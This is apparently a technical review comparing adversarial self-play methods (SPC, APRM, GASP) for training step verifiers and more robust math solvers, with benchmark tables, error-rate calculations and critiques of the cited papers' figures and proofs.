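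SPC's search never returns to a step it has accepted, so if the critic misses an error, the solver builds on it. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) notes that long solutions tend to amplify the errors of learned step verifiers, and proposes occasionally erasing text the model has already written.

Chen and colleagues use self-consistency, running the guided search five times on the same problem and taking the most common final answer. This offers some protection against an error in one search, since the other four can outvote it.

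### Results with three solvers

Chen and colleagues tested the search on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and on the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a harder contest for high-school students. The first table gives the percentage of MATH500 problems solved. Every row with self-consistency uses five solutions or five searches. The PRM is Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K, the stronger of the two PRMs they tried.

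| MATH500 | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver alone | 47.0 | 78.0 | 87.7 |
| PRM scoring finished solutions | 54.6 | 82.8 | 84.2 |
| Critic-guided search | 54.5 | 83.0 | 92.3 |
| Self-consistency | 55.6 | 82.0 | 92.2 |
| Self-consistency with the PRM | 60.4 | 84.6 | 91.8 |
| Self-consistency with guided search | 62.8 | 85.2 | 94.0 |

One guided search does about as well as a vote among five ordinary solutions. Combining guided search with voting works best for all three solvers, beating voting alone by 7.2, 3.2 and 1.8 points. It also beats self-consistency with the PRM by 2.4, 0.6 and 2.2 points on 500 problems, but none of these three leads is clearly larger than chance.

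| AIME 2024 | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver alone | 4.27 | 14.4 | 53.8 |
| PRM scoring finished solutions | 3.33 | 16.7 | 63.3 |
| Critic-guided search | 5.63 | 17.7 | 52.6 |
| Self-consistency | 3.33 | 16.7 | 70.0 |
| Self-consistency with the PRM | 3.33 | 16.7 | 73.3 |
| Self-consistency with guided search | 6.67 | 23.3 | 73.3 |

The most striking AIME result is Qwen's rise from 16.7% with self-consistency alone to 23.3% with guided search added, or from five problems to seven. Even if the methods differed on only those two problems, both problems would favor the same method half the time by chance. For the distilled R1 model, adding guided search to self-consistency gains one problem, and the result ties with the PRM's.

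The averages for single searches are steadier. Chen and colleagues report at least three runs for each, and the two figures for Llama are consistent with an average over 32 runs. Even with 32 runs, the distilled model's drop from 53.8% to 52.6% is within the noise, so the critic alone made no measurable difference for that model.

### What independent steps would predict

Suppose a solver gets 10% of its steps wrong, and the critic rejects 77.7% of wrong steps and accepts 77.7% of correct ones (its average on ProcessBench). Out of 1,000 proposed steps, the critic sorts them like this:

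| | Critic accepts | Critic rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 900 correct steps | 699 | 201 |
| 100 wrong steps | 22 | 78 |

Only 3.1% of the accepted steps are wrong. Just 28% of the rejected steps are wrong, so most rejections are mistaken, but each false alarm only leads to another attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance that a ten-step solution has no errors rises from 35% (0.9^10) to 73% (0.969^10). The search would almost never run out of attempts, because the critic would reject all five at fewer than two steps in 1,000.

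A short formula covers any starting error rate:

odds of a correct step after checking = odds before × correct recall / (1 − error recall)

With both recalls at 0.777, the critic multiplies the odds by about 3.5. Odds of 9 to 1 become about 31 to 1.

The real gains are far smaller than the formula predicts. If each solution has seven steps and is right only when every step is right, the formula predicts that guided search would raise Llama's accuracy on MATH500 from 47% to about 80%. The actual result was 54.5%. For Qwen, the prediction is 93% and the result was 83%.

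### Mistakes that come back

The calculation assumes that each new attempt is independent and has the same 10% chance of error. But a solver that can't do a step will keep getting it wrong. If the solver fails one hard step of a ten-step problem 90% of the time and each of the other nine 1% of the time, its average error rate is still about 10%, but its chance of an error-free solution is 9%. Guided search with the same critic raises this to only 22%. At the hard step, the search uses all five attempts about a fifth of the time, and the step it then lets through is nearly always wrong.

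On MATH500, guided search removed 14% of Llama's failures, 23% of Qwen's and 37% of the distilled R1 model's. This may be because when a stronger solver fails, it is more likely to have made a slip that it can avoid on the next try.

Regeneration also doesn't filter out every error. The critic accepts some errors as often as it accepts correct steps, and for those the formula's multiplier falls to 1, so retrying doesn't make them less common. If the critic accepts a particular error more often than it accepts correct steps, the search makes that error more common.

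Sometimes there is no single bad step to reject. In *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the reasoning model Qwen3-14B's chance of reaching the right answer after each paragraph of one solution. The chance fell from 89% to 19%, yet no drop between neighbouring paragraphs was large enough to detect. They estimate that detecting the average drop, about 5 percentage points, would take around 1,600 continuations each from before and after the step.

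They also had the solver write alternative next steps from one fixed point and ran 16 continuations from each. Of 27 usable alternatives, only two had a success rate of 50% or less, and the median was 94%. When most alternatives are this good, a useful checker has to accept nearly all of them and flag the rare bad one.

SPC's critic is much less selective than that on reasoning models' long chains of thought. On DeltaBench it recognizes 68.2% of correct steps and 52.8% of wrong ones, which gives a multiplier of only 1.4. Filtering with it would cut a 10% error rate to about 7% and reject a third of all steps. This is consistent with the distilled R1 model's lack of improvement on AIME, but not with its 4.6-point gain on MATH500, unless the critic is more accurate on the model's reasoning about easier problems.

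Xiong and colleagues compared several ways of rejecting steps on problems from recent mathematics contests. LATTS, an existing method, uses a separate verifier, as SPC does. Their method adds a small trained component to the solver. This component outputs an acceptance score without writing a critique. The table shows average accuracy over five problem sets and the amount of text generated relative to a single solution.

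| Method | Qwen3-14B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | gpt-oss-20b | Text generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solution | 54.5 | 25.1 | 56.7 | 1 |
| Rejecting steps at random | 54.5 | 20.9 | 60.3 | 1.14–1.26 |
| LATTS, separate verifier | 56.2 | 24.8 | 56.3 | 1.11–1.14 |
| Component trained on the solver | 64.6 | 30.5 | 66.8 | 1.21–1.40 |
| Vote among eight solutions | 62.4 | 30.2 | 70.6 | 7.34–8.11 |

The separate verifier slightly helped one of the three solvers and did not help the other two. On gpt-oss-20b, it did worse than rejecting steps at random. The trained critic came close to or beat voting among eight solutions, while generating much less text.

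Xiong and colleagues emphasize comparing steps that continue the same partial solution. A verifier can do well on ordinary tests by detecting that a problem is hard or that a solution has already gone wrong, but neither ability helps it choose between two next steps. SPC's critic should have some ability to make this choice, since it scored 75.8% on PRM800K's test pairs, which measure exactly that. Unlike Xiong and colleagues' component, though, it never trained on the final results of searches it had guided.

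### Which errors a search can afford

In a search, a false alarm only leads to another attempt, while a missed error stays in the solution. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) uses this asymmetry to develop a theory of when an imperfect checker can make a weak solver reliable.

They assume that, from any correct partial solution, the solver has at least some chance α of writing a correct next step. On its own, it may complete a solution of L steps only α^L of the time. With α = 0.5 and ten steps, that is about one time in 1,000. Their procedure has the solver retry each step until the checker accepts one, and gives up with "I don't know" after about

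(1/α) × ln(L/δ)

attempts, where δ is the tolerated chance of running out of attempts by bad luck. For α = 0.5, L = 10 and δ = 1%, this allows 14 attempts per step. For α = 0.1 it allows 70. SPC's limit of five is low by this standard. Even a perfect critic would see five wrong attempts in a row 3% of the time at α = 0.5, and somewhere in a ten-step solution 27% of the time.

Balcan and colleagues prove two bounds for a checker trained by their method. They hold with probability 1 − δ over the training:

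- The chance of producing a wrong solution is at most ε_s.
- The chance of answering "I don't know" is at most (1 − γ) + ε_c + ε_s + δ.

Here γ is the share of problems on which the solver meets the assumption about α. The checker's error rates per problem are ε_s for accepting wrong steps and ε_c for rejecting correct ones. Both rates fall as the checker trains on more problems.

The bound on wrong solutions depends only on the errors the critic misses, and these add up quickly over the steps of a problem. In the ten-step example, SPC's critic misses at least one wrong step 27% of the time, so ε_s would be 0.27. SPC also cannot abstain. When five attempts fail, it keeps a step that the critic has just rejected. This doesn't lower its benchmark score, because a wrong answer and no answer score the same, but someone relying on the solution would usually prefer to know that the search had failed.

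The theory also suggests that a critic used for search should lean towards rejection, as SPC's first-round critic did on PRM800K. If both critics keep their recalls from that test, 10% of generated steps are wrong, and the generator gets up to five independent attempts at each step, search with the first-round critic would produce an error-free ten-step solution 75% of the time, compared with 71% for the final critic. The first-round critic would also reject 45% of all steps, compared with 30%. Chen and colleagues report no search results for the first-round critic, so it is unknown whether the more balanced final critic guides search better.

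These guarantees depend on strong assumptions. The class of checkers being trained must include a perfect one, and an expert must label steps during training. A "correct" step must also leave the problem solvable, which is a stricter condition than the one SPC's critic checks.

Balcan and colleagues also prove that a checker should be trained on searches it has guided itself. A mistaken rejection can lead the solver to propose a new kind of error. Searches guided by a perfect expert contain no mistaken rejections, so a checker trained only on those searches has no examples of what follows one. In the worst case, such a checker must either reject correct steps at a rate that more data does not reduce, or miss errors at a rate of order d/m, where m is the number of training problems and d measures how complex the set of possible checkers is. Training the checker on its own searches reduces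 the rate of missed errors to roughly 1/m.

The proof needs a solver that responds to rejection, but SPC's solver, as described, starts each attempt afresh. A milder version of the problem remains because SPC trains its critic mostly on steps that follow correct partial solutions. During a search, every error the critic misses becomes part of the partial solution, and the critic then has to judge steps that build on it.

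### More searches or more votes

Chen and colleagues call their comparison of self-consistency methods fair because each method uses five outputs. But the methods don't use equal amounts of computation, because guided search also generates steps that it discards and a critique of every attempt. Chen and colleagues don't report total computation, and the instructions for their released code don't list a script for the search, which readers could have used to measure it.

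In the ten-step example, the solver makes about 1.4 attempts for every step it keeps. If each critique is twice as long as the step it judges, five guided searches with Llama-3.1-8B, which is about the critic's size, take roughly as much compute as 21 ordinary solutions. With Qwen2.5-32B, a much larger solver, five searches take roughly as much as ten of its ordinary solutions.

Fadeeva and colleagues measured accuracy against computation for a search much like SPC's. It allows at most five attempts per step and takes a vote over five searches. Instead of the critic, it uses a PRM and a second model that predicts whether the partial solution will lead to the right answer. It accepts each step with a probability that depends on both models' scores. If it rejects all five attempts, it chooses one at random, favouring high scores, whereas SPC keeps the last.

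The table shows the percentage of MATH problems that each of three small solvers solved. The numbers in brackets are the estimated computation per problem, in trillions of arithmetic operations. In the weighted vote, each solution counts in proportion to its PRM score.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One solution | 70.6 (2) | 36.2 (5) | 67.2 (8) |
| Vote among 5 | 75.2 (9) | 38.6 (19) | 74.7 (35) |
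| Vote among 25 | 76.5 (45) | 50.9 (92) | 78.6 (173) |
| Weighted vote among 25 | 80.5 (253) | 57.3 (307) | 80.8 (477) |
| Five guided searches | 81.2 (265) | 67.4 (732) | 81.5 (472) |

Five guided searches took between 13 and 39 times as much computation as a vote among five solutions, mainly because the PRM is larger than the solvers. The weighted vote among 25 solutions is a fairer comparison because, for Qwen and Gemma, it uses about as much computation as guided search, which scores only 0.7 points higher. Most of the benefit on these problems comes from having a PRM, with little added by using it to guide the search.

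Guided search did much better for Llama, the weakest of the three solvers, beating the weighted vote by 10 points with about 2.4 times the compute. Checking each step should help most with a weak solver, because a vote has few correct solutions to choose from when the solver rarely finishes one. On 100 MATH problems with the Qwen solver, at least one of five ordinary solutions was right for 80 problems, and at least one of five guided searches was right for 85.

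These results make SPC's own gains hard to interpret. Going from 5 to 25 votes added 1.3 points for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B but 12.3 for Llama-3.2-3B. If SPC's Llama solver behaves similarly, spending the same compute on extra votes could provide much or all of the 7.2-point gain that guided search added to voting among five solutions.

### Correct steps that go nowhere

A critic that checks only correctness can approve a solution that makes no progress toward the answer. In one of Fadeeva and colleagues' examples, a sequence starts at a, and each term is twice the previous one plus 1. The problem asks how many numbers derived from the first terms can all be prime. Beam search, which keeps the partial solutions with the highest step scores, listed terms up to the twenty-first and never reached the argument about primes, even though nearly every step received a perfect score of 1.000.

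SPC's search should be less prone to this, because it takes the first step that passes rather than looking for the safest one. Fadeeva and colleagues' results support that. Adding the second model's predictions raised beam search's average score over five benchmarks in mathematics, science, common sense and logic from 46.0% to 53.6%, but raised guided search's only from 61.0% to 61.9% at one setting and from 61.8% to 63.1% at another.

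How far to trust the scores is a separate choice. Fadeeva and colleagues raise them to a power, also written α but unrelated to the α in *Verify to Amplify*. A higher power makes the search more selective. They prove that if the logarithm of the verifier's score for a complete solution is never off by more than δ, the error changes the probability of any set of solutions by at most

tanh(αδ/2)

With δ = 0.1, this limit is 5% at α = 1 and 46% at α = 10. A more selective search therefore benefits more from a good verifier but is also harmed more by a bad one. It also runs out of attempts more often. On MATH, all five attempts failed at 11% of steps with α = 1 and at 26% with α = 20. On the harder OlympiadBench, the figures were 44% and 85%. Chen and colleagues don't report how often SPC's search uses all its attempts.

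Guided search can do worse than no guidance when the verifier favors solutions that misread the task. One question in Fadeeva and colleagues' tests asks whether "pink" belongs on a dictionary page that runs from "parrot" to "property". It does, and a plain vote gave the right answer. Guided search gave the wrong answer because the PRM gave higher scores to solutions that looked for a connection in meaning between the words.

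## Two later versions of the game

SPC's completion test takes a lot of computation, and it can label a correct step as wrong. Two later projects do without it. Juneja and colleagues still train a step judge, APRM (Adversarially Trained PRM), but they check the rewritten steps with fixed rules. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues, 2026) drops the judge as well. Its method, GASP, plants an error in a model's own solution and trains the model to reach the right answer anyway.

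### Checking a step by rule

Both of APRM's players start from Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. The generator takes a step from a reference solution in the MATH dataset and rewrites it to contain a mistake. The other player, a process reward model (PRM), classifies the step as correct or incorrect.

The program compares each rewritten step with a trusted version from the reference solution. Juneja and colleagues prefer this comparison because it is fast and doesn't need a person or a large AI judge. The program first checks that the rewrite is a plausible variant of the original. The rewrite must be between half and twice the original's length, and at most about 35% of its characters may differ. A small language model also rates how similar the two steps are in meaning, and the score must fall between 0.5 and 0.9, where 1 means identical.

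The program then looks for signs of an error.

| Check | Sign of an error |
|---|---|
| Symbolic | The two steps don't simplify to the same expression |
| Numeric | Their values differ by more than a millionth for some test input |
| Algebraic | The rewrite contains an illegal operation, such as division by zero |
| Theorems | The rewrite uses a theorem whose conditions don't hold |
| Units | The units are inconsistent |
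| Names and numbers | The steps share between 50% and 95% of their names, numbers and operators |
| Symbols | A symbol plays a different role in the rewrite |

In the fraction problem, the correct step is 5x = 6x − 14. If the generator changes it to 5x = 6x − 7, the right-hand sides differ by 7, and both the symbolic and the numeric check find the mistake.

But the formula in the paper counts a rewrite as wrong only if all seven signs are present. The line 5x = 6x − 7 involves no division, theorem or units, so it would count as correct, and the generator would lose a point for failing to introduce an error. The same would happen with almost any ordinary slip. Juneja and colleagues presumably ran a program with a looser rule, since training would hardly work otherwise. The paper gives their project page as the address for the code, but the page describes the check in words and shows no code.

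Even a sensible version of the rule would make some mistakes. If the generator reverses every sign and writes −5x = −6x + 14, the new equation is true, but the program could label it an error because it doesn't match the original expression. The upper limit on similarity probably removes some of the smallest slips, since changing one digit in a long sentence barely changes its meaning score. Deciding whether a theorem's conditions hold can be as hard as the original problem, yet the paper lists this check in a single line.

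A rule-based check has one clear advantage over the completion test because it doesn't depend on the final answer. One of the paper's examples asks for the value of (x⁵ − 1)/(x − 1) at x = 1. The solver cancels x − 1 and gets 5, which is the expected answer. The cancellation is invalid because it divides by zero at x = 1, and 5 is only the value the expression approaches. A solver continuing from this step would usually still answer 5, so a completion test would miss the error. APRM flagged it, but ReST-MCTS, a PRM trained on solutions found by tree search, did not.

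### Payoffs and updates

The generator earns +1 if its step is wrong and the PRM accepts it, 0 if the step is wrong and the PRM catches it, and −1 if the step is still correct. In SPC, a caught error also costs a point. To see the difference this makes, let v be the share of rewrites that are really wrong and f the share of those that fool the PRM. The APRM generator's average reward is

vf − (1 − v) = v(1 + f) − 1

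A generator that always writes obvious errors (v = 1, f = 0) gets an average reward of zero. One that writes an error only half the time, but fools the PRM with 90% of those errors, averages −0.05. APRM therefore rewards the first generator slightly more, although the PRM would learn far more from the second one's errors. This scoring helps a weak generator early in training by giving it useful feedback, because its score rises as soon as it produces real errors of any kind.

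The PRM gets a reward of +1 for a correct classification and −1 for a wrong one. Half of its training steps come unchanged from the reference solutions. The other half are wrong steps from current and earlier versions of the generator, so that the PRM can still detect simple errors. Because Llama has edited all the wrong steps and none of the correct ones, the PRM could score well by recognizing signs of editing. Keeping the rewrites close to the originals weakens those signs but doesn't remove them.

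Training alternates between the players, updating one five times while the other stays fixed. Both use PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), a standard reinforcement learning method that limits how much each update can change the model. The whole run took about 72 GPU-hours, compared with 60 for ReST-MCTS.

Juneja and colleagues print three of the generator's rewrites for one problem to show how the errors change. A die has the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8 on its faces. If the first roll is odd, every odd number on the die doubles, and if it is even, every even number halves. The question is how likely a 2 is on the second roll.

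After 500 training steps, the generator simply miscounts and writes that the die has three odd faces and three even ones. After 1,000, it misreads the rule and doubles all six numbers when the first roll is odd. After 3,000, it works out both cases correctly: the chance of a 2 is 2/6 after an odd roll and 1/6 after an even one. It then takes the plain average of the two and gets 1/4. But the first roll is odd only a third of the time, so the right answer is

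(1/3 × 2/6) + (2/3 × 1/6) = 2/9

The last error is much harder to spot than the first, because the arithmetic is right and only the method is wrong. But the paper prints just one correct step beside the three rewrites, and the last two look nothing like it. If the 35% limit applied to them, they must be rewrites of later steps in the solution. Those steps offer more chances for a conceptual mistake than counting faces does, so the example doesn't show how much of the change came from training.

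### A convergence proof with a gap

Two models that learn against each other can go round in circles, each undoing the other's progress. Juneja and colleagues use an update meant to dampen this, called optimistic gradient descent-ascent (OGDA):

z_(t+1) = z_t − η[2F(z_t) − F(z_(t−1))]

Here z_t stands for both players' parameters at step t, F gives the direction of the ordinary update, and η is the step size. Subtracting the previous direction adjusts each update for where the game is heading. Both players also get a bonus for varied output and a penalty for moving away from their starting models.

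The paper proves that OGDA converges to a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone, if the game is strongly monotone. Roughly, this means that the players' combined updates always pull them back towards a single point. Juneja and colleagues argue that the penalties guarantee strong monotonicity by making each player's own objective strongly concave, or shaped like a dome with one peak.

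That doesn't follow. Suppose one player chooses x to maximize −x²/2 + 2xy and the other chooses y to maximize −y²/2 + 2xy. Each objective is a dome in that player's own variable, but each player's best reply is twice the other's choice, so they can drive each other upwards forever. APRM's penalties also have weights of only 0.01, and an objective that is a dome over probabilities may not be one over a neural network's parameters. Juneja and colleagues present the theorem as a guarantee that their method converges, though they acknowledge that large-scale training needs more study. The theorem is better read as a reason for choosing OGDA.

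### APRM's results, recomputed

The main experiment uses the PRM to guide the search of four open solver models on five problem sets: MATH500, OlympiadBench, JEEBench (from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges), the 2025 AIME, and the AMC (an easier American contest). Juneja and colleagues report an average gain of 3.4 points over ReST-MCTS, the strongest of the trained PRMs they compared.

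Their own table doesn't give this figure. The next table shows APRM's lead over ReST-MCTS in points, calculated first from the printed averages and then from the individual scores.

| Solver | From printed averages | Problem sets count equally | Questions count equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 2.7 | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 12.6 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.3 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
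| Average | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.4 |

The largest discrepancy comes from the ReST-MCTS average for Gemma-3-27B. The paper gives it as 72.6, but the mean of the five scores is 79.9. Most of the printed averages seem to weight every question equally, which would make this one 82.6, so 72.6 is probably a typo.

The wrong figure also supports one of the paper's main arguments. Juneja and colleagues write that a PRM trained on fixed data stops helping as solvers get stronger. Their evidence is that ReST-MCTS goes from 1.6 points better than the best prompting method with Gemma-3-12B to 7.6 points worse with Gemma-3-27B. With 82.6 in place of 72.6, it is 2.4 points better with the larger model. The table therefore doesn't suggest that fixed PRMs go out of date, although *Math-Shepherd*'s results do.

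The "AIME25" and "AMC" column headings also appear to be swapped. The prompting methods' scores under "AIME25", such as 85.5% and 69.9%, fit 71 and 58 right answers out of 83, the number of questions in the AMC set. Their scores under "AMC" fit a 30-question test, and the two 2025 AIME papers have 15 questions each. The stated gain of 5.3 points on JEEBench also looks misplaced, since the individual scores give an average gain of 3.1 points on JEEBench and 5.2 on OlympiadBench. On MATH500, which is closest to APRM's training data, APRM ties with ReST-MCTS for one solver and does slightly worse for the other three.

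A gain of 2.3 or 2.4 points may still be real. The sets contain about 850 questions, so no single solver's lead reaches two standard errors, but the lead averaged across all four solvers is about two and a half standard errors if the mistakes are independent. Some of the baselines look less carefully measured. With GPT-OSS-20B, the scores for Lightman and colleagues' method are 80.0, 55.0, 70.0, 80.0 and 45.0, which is unusually round for test results.

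APRM's advantage is larger when its scores serve as rewards for training a solver. Juneja and colleagues trained Gemma-3-12B on MATH problems with GRPO. Its accuracy on MATH500 rose from 76.8% to 80.0% with a reward for correct final answers alone, to 83.0% when they added ReST-MCTS's scores, and to 86.8% when they added APRM's instead. If the test used all 500 problems, APRM's lead is nearly three standard errors over the final-answer reward and less than two over ReST-MCTS.

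This reward adds up the PRM's scores for all the steps in a solution, so the solver could gain by cutting its work into more steps. Twelve steps that each score 0.8 earn 9.6 points, while six steps that each score 0.95 earn only 5.7. The benchmark accuracies show that the solver did more than add steps, but its solutions may have become longer than necessary.

The ablations, which remove one part of the method at a time, are the least convincing results. The table shows accuracy with GPT-OSS-20B.

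| Version | MATH | JEEBench | OlympiadBench | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full APRM | 91.0 | 73.0 | 90.0 | 85.2 |
| Without the bonus for varied output | 86.4 | 69.4 | 85.5 | 80.9 |
| Without OGDA | 84.6 | 67.9 | 83.7 | 79.2 |
| Without either | 83.6 | 67.2 | 82.8 | 78.4 |

The second, third and fourth rows are 95%, 93% and 92% of the first in every column, to within about a tenth of a point. Scores on different sets of problems would be very unlikely to fall by almost exactly the same proportion. The pattern doesn't show how the numbers arose, but it needs an explanation before they can count as evidence. If they are sound, both parts are essential, and without them the game produces a worse PRM than ReST-MCTS. Even then, they would not show whether an opponent that keeps learning is better than one that doesn't, because none of these versions freezes the generator.

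The results on SciBench, a set of college-level science problems, have a similar problem. With Gemma-3-12B as the solver, APRM scored between 3% and 4% higher than ReST-MCTS, in relative terms, in all ten subjects. Prompting alone did better than either, averaging 47.6% against APRM's 43.2%. With the two GPT-OSS solvers, APRM scored one or two points higher than both alternatives. Juneja and colleagues give a chemistry example in which APRM flags a failure to convert centimetres to metres, but the printed solution converts them correctly, so it may be the repaired version.

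They also tried Llama-2-13B in place of Llama-3.1-8B for one or both players. Using the 13B model in both roles raised accuracy by about 3.8 points, and enlarging the generator helped more than enlarging the PRM. They suggest that a larger generator produces a wider range of errors. That is plausible, but Llama 2 is an older family and much weaker at mathematics, so the models differ in more than size.

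The paper has since been accepted for ICML 2026, a leading machine learning conference. Neither its conference page nor the project page gives corrected figures, and the project page repeats the 3.4-point claim.

### Recovering from a planted error

GASP addresses a different weakness, the solver's tendency to treat existing working as true. A solver that gets a problem right on its own will often fail if someone changes a few lines of its working. SPC and APRM would have another model check the working, but in GASP, Li and colleagues train the solver itself to notice and fix the errors.

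One model plays both roles, with different instructions for each. They call the role that plants errors the polluter. The game goes like this:

1. The solver writes a correct solution to a MATH problem that it can solve reliably, meaning that the untrained model got it right four times out of four.
2. The program cuts the solution at the start or after 25%, 50% or 75% of its length, and takes out the next 10% or so.
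3. The polluter edits this short passage so that it contains an error but still reads naturally.
4. The solver sees the problem, the solution up to the cut and the edited passage, and continues from there.
5. If the final answer is right, the solver earns 1 and the polluter 0. If it is wrong, the polluter earns 1 and the solver 0.

GASP does not check whether the edited passage is wrong. This would be a serious flaw in SPC, because the critic would learn from false labels, but GASP does not label steps and only checks the final answer against the answer key. If the polluter makes a harmless edit, the solver is still right to reach the correct answer, and the polluter earns no reward. If the polluter writes something true but distracting, the solver gets useful practice in ignoring distractions.

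The polluter's instructions keep its errors fairly simple. If the passage contains numbers, the polluter must change those rather than add new sentences, and if it contains equations, the polluter must make at least one false. One suggested edit turns 10 − 1 = 9 into 10 − 1 = 8. Many of the planted errors are therefore local slips that a careful reader could find without understanding the whole solution.

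Training uses GRPO for both roles, alternating between five updates for the solver and five for the polluter. Because the roles share one set of parameters, every update to one also changes the other.

### Learning from its own repairs

At first, the solver seldom recovers, and a group of attempts that all fail provides no training signal for GRPO. Li and colleagues use groups of 64, so 94% of groups contain no success if the chance of recovery is 0.1%. When a group contains one success, GRPO gives it an advantage of about 7.9 and each of the 63 failures about −0.13, so the direction of the update depends heavily on one lucky attempt.

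Their remedy is called repair guidance. The model sees the original passage and the corrupted one side by side and writes a repair of one to four sentences that would follow naturally after the corrupted passage. The training then makes the model more likely to write this repair when it sees only the corrupted version. The solver's objective becomes

J_GRPO + λ log π_θ(repair | problem, partial solution, corrupted passage)

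The weight λ is 0.07 for the three smaller models and 0.04 for the largest, and falls to zero by the end of training. The model is given the answer while it writes the repair, then has to learn to write the repair without the answer.

A stronger model could write the repairs instead. Li and colleagues argue that the model's own repairs work better because they are closer to what it would naturally write. They derive an estimate of how much one small update towards a repair w improves the solver's chance of success:

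gain ≈ η × ω × π_θ(w | s) × Q × ‖∇_θ log π_θ(w | s)‖²

Here s is the solver's entire input, η is the step size, ω is the weight on the repair, and Q is the chance of success once the solver has written the repair. The last factor measures how strongly the parameters affect the repair's probability. The gain is proportional to π_θ(w | s), so a repair that is already likely under the model should help more.

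The formula is a weak explanation of the result. It leaves out the update's effect on every other wording of the repair, on the assumption that this effect is small. But if a repair has 40 tokens, each with a probability of 50%, the chance of writing exactly that repair is about one in a trillion. Nearly all the benefit must come from making similar repairs more likely, which the formula leaves out. The simpler reason, that a model has to change less to imitate its own writing than text from another source, still makes sense.

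A toy experiment shows the problem more clearly. Li and colleagues trained a program to cross a maze from one starting point, then moved the start to a misleading corridor. When rewarded only for reaching the goal, the program wandered for a long time and partly forgot the original route. When it also imitated its own successful returns to that route, it learned to get back quickly and then followed the path it already knew.

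### How well GASP works

Li and colleagues tested four open reasoning models. To measure recovery, they had GPT-5 corrupt solutions to grade-school problems from GSM8K and recorded how often each model still reached the right answer. To test error-finding, they used MR-GSM8K, in which a model must locate the first wrong step in a given solution and explain the error. The table shows the percentages before and after training. The main results cover only problems that a model reliably solves without interference, and the columns headed "all" cover the full tests.

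| Model | Recovery, reliably solved | Recovery, all | Finding errors, reliably solved | Finding errors, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 12.4 → 95.6 | 9.8 → 78.5 | 12.1 → 87.4 | 4.5 → 43.7 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 14.3 → 98.6 | 10.2 → 79.7 | 13.8 → 90.2 | 6.2 → 46.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 13.8 → 98.2 | 8.9 → 81.2 | 15.4 → 92.8 | 10.7 → 59.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.7 → 98.7 | 7.2 → 85.7 | 18.2 → 95.1 | 16.2 → 72.7 |

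These gains are large, and the gains in finding errors are more surprising because the training never has the models judge a solution. Learning to recover from errors apparently taught them to recognize and describe errors too. On the full test, though, the smallest model still fails on more than half the solutions. A model can hardly explain a mistake in a problem it can't solve, so the scores on reliably solved problems are a poor predictor of how GASP would do on harder ones.

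The recovery scores partly reflect help from the text before the error. After training, the smallest model solves 70.3% of GSM8K from scratch but 78.5% when it continues from a corrupted solution, probably because up to three quarters of that solution is intact and comes from a successful attempt.

Training also raised accuracy on ordinary GSM8K problems, with no planted errors, by 4.5 to 11.6 points. Some of this gain may come from the models learning to finish sooner, because the training cuts off each attempt after 1,024 tokens and reasoning models often write much more. The models also became less sensitive to changes in a problem's wording. On reworded GSM8K problems, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 53.6% to 89.8%.

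The models improved far less at correcting their own mistakes. Li and colleagues gave each model its own wrong solutions to GSM8K problems and told it to find the error and try again. The models fixed 0.2% to 4.2% of these problems before training and 6.1% to 10.7% afterwards. A planted slip stands out because it contradicts what the model would otherwise have written, whereas a model's own mistake usually fits its understanding of the problem, which practice with planted slips does little to change.

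### Does the opponent need to learn?

Li and colleagues compared several versions of their method, some of which address a question that SPC and APRM do not answer. The table shows recovery on all the problems.

| Version | R1-Distill-1.5B | DeepScaleR-1.5B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.8 | 10.2 | 8.9 | 7.2 |
| No repair guidance | 26.3 | 19.6 | 28.5 | 34.4 |
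| Polluter never trained | 30.8 | 23.1 | 33.2 | 40.2 |
| Repairs written by GPT-5 | 35.5 | 26.5 | 38.5 | 46.4 |
| Errors planted by GPT-5 | 74.2 | 75.0 | 78.0 | 83.0 |
| Full GASP | 78.5 | 79.7 | 81.2 | 85.7 |

The quality of the planted errors seems to matter much more than whether the polluter keeps adapting to the solver. Training the polluter appears to add more than 45 points, but solvers trained against GPT-5, which doesn't adapt, do almost as well as those trained with full GASP. An adaptive polluter still adds about three to five points, even though GPT-5 also planted the errors in the test, which should favour the solvers trained against it.

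These comparisons are less reliable because, for all four models, the scores with GPT-5's repairs are 1.35 times the scores without guidance, to the last printed digit. The same is true of the four pairs of scores for finding errors. The scores are supposed to be averages over separate training runs on different models, so such an exact ratio is hard to explain. The scores for the full method don't show this pattern, but the evidence for GASP's individual parts comes from rows of the table that do.

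The results also cast doubt on the explanation for repair guidance. On the main recovery test, the smallest model succeeds 12.4% of the time before any training. If every corrupted solution had that chance of recovery, only about one in 5,000 groups of 64 would contain no success. Successes could be scarce in training only if the polluter's errors are much harder to recover from than GPT-5's, or if the chance of recovery varies widely and is close to zero for many solutions.

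### Three designs compared

| | SPC | APRM | GASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players | Two copies of one model | Two copies of one model | One model with two sets of instructions |
| What the generator rewrites | One step of a solver's correct solution | One step of a reference solution | About 10% of the model's own correct solution |
| What decides that the rewrite is wrong | Completion test | Rule-based comparison with the original step | Nothing |
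| What earns the generator a reward | A wrong step that the critic accepts | A wrong step that the PRM accepts | A wrong final answer from the solver |
| What earns the other player a reward | A right verdict | A right classification | A right final answer |
| When the players learn | After each round, from stored games | In turns of five updates | In turns of five updates |
| What the training is meant to produce | A critic that explains its verdicts | A PRM | A more robust solver |

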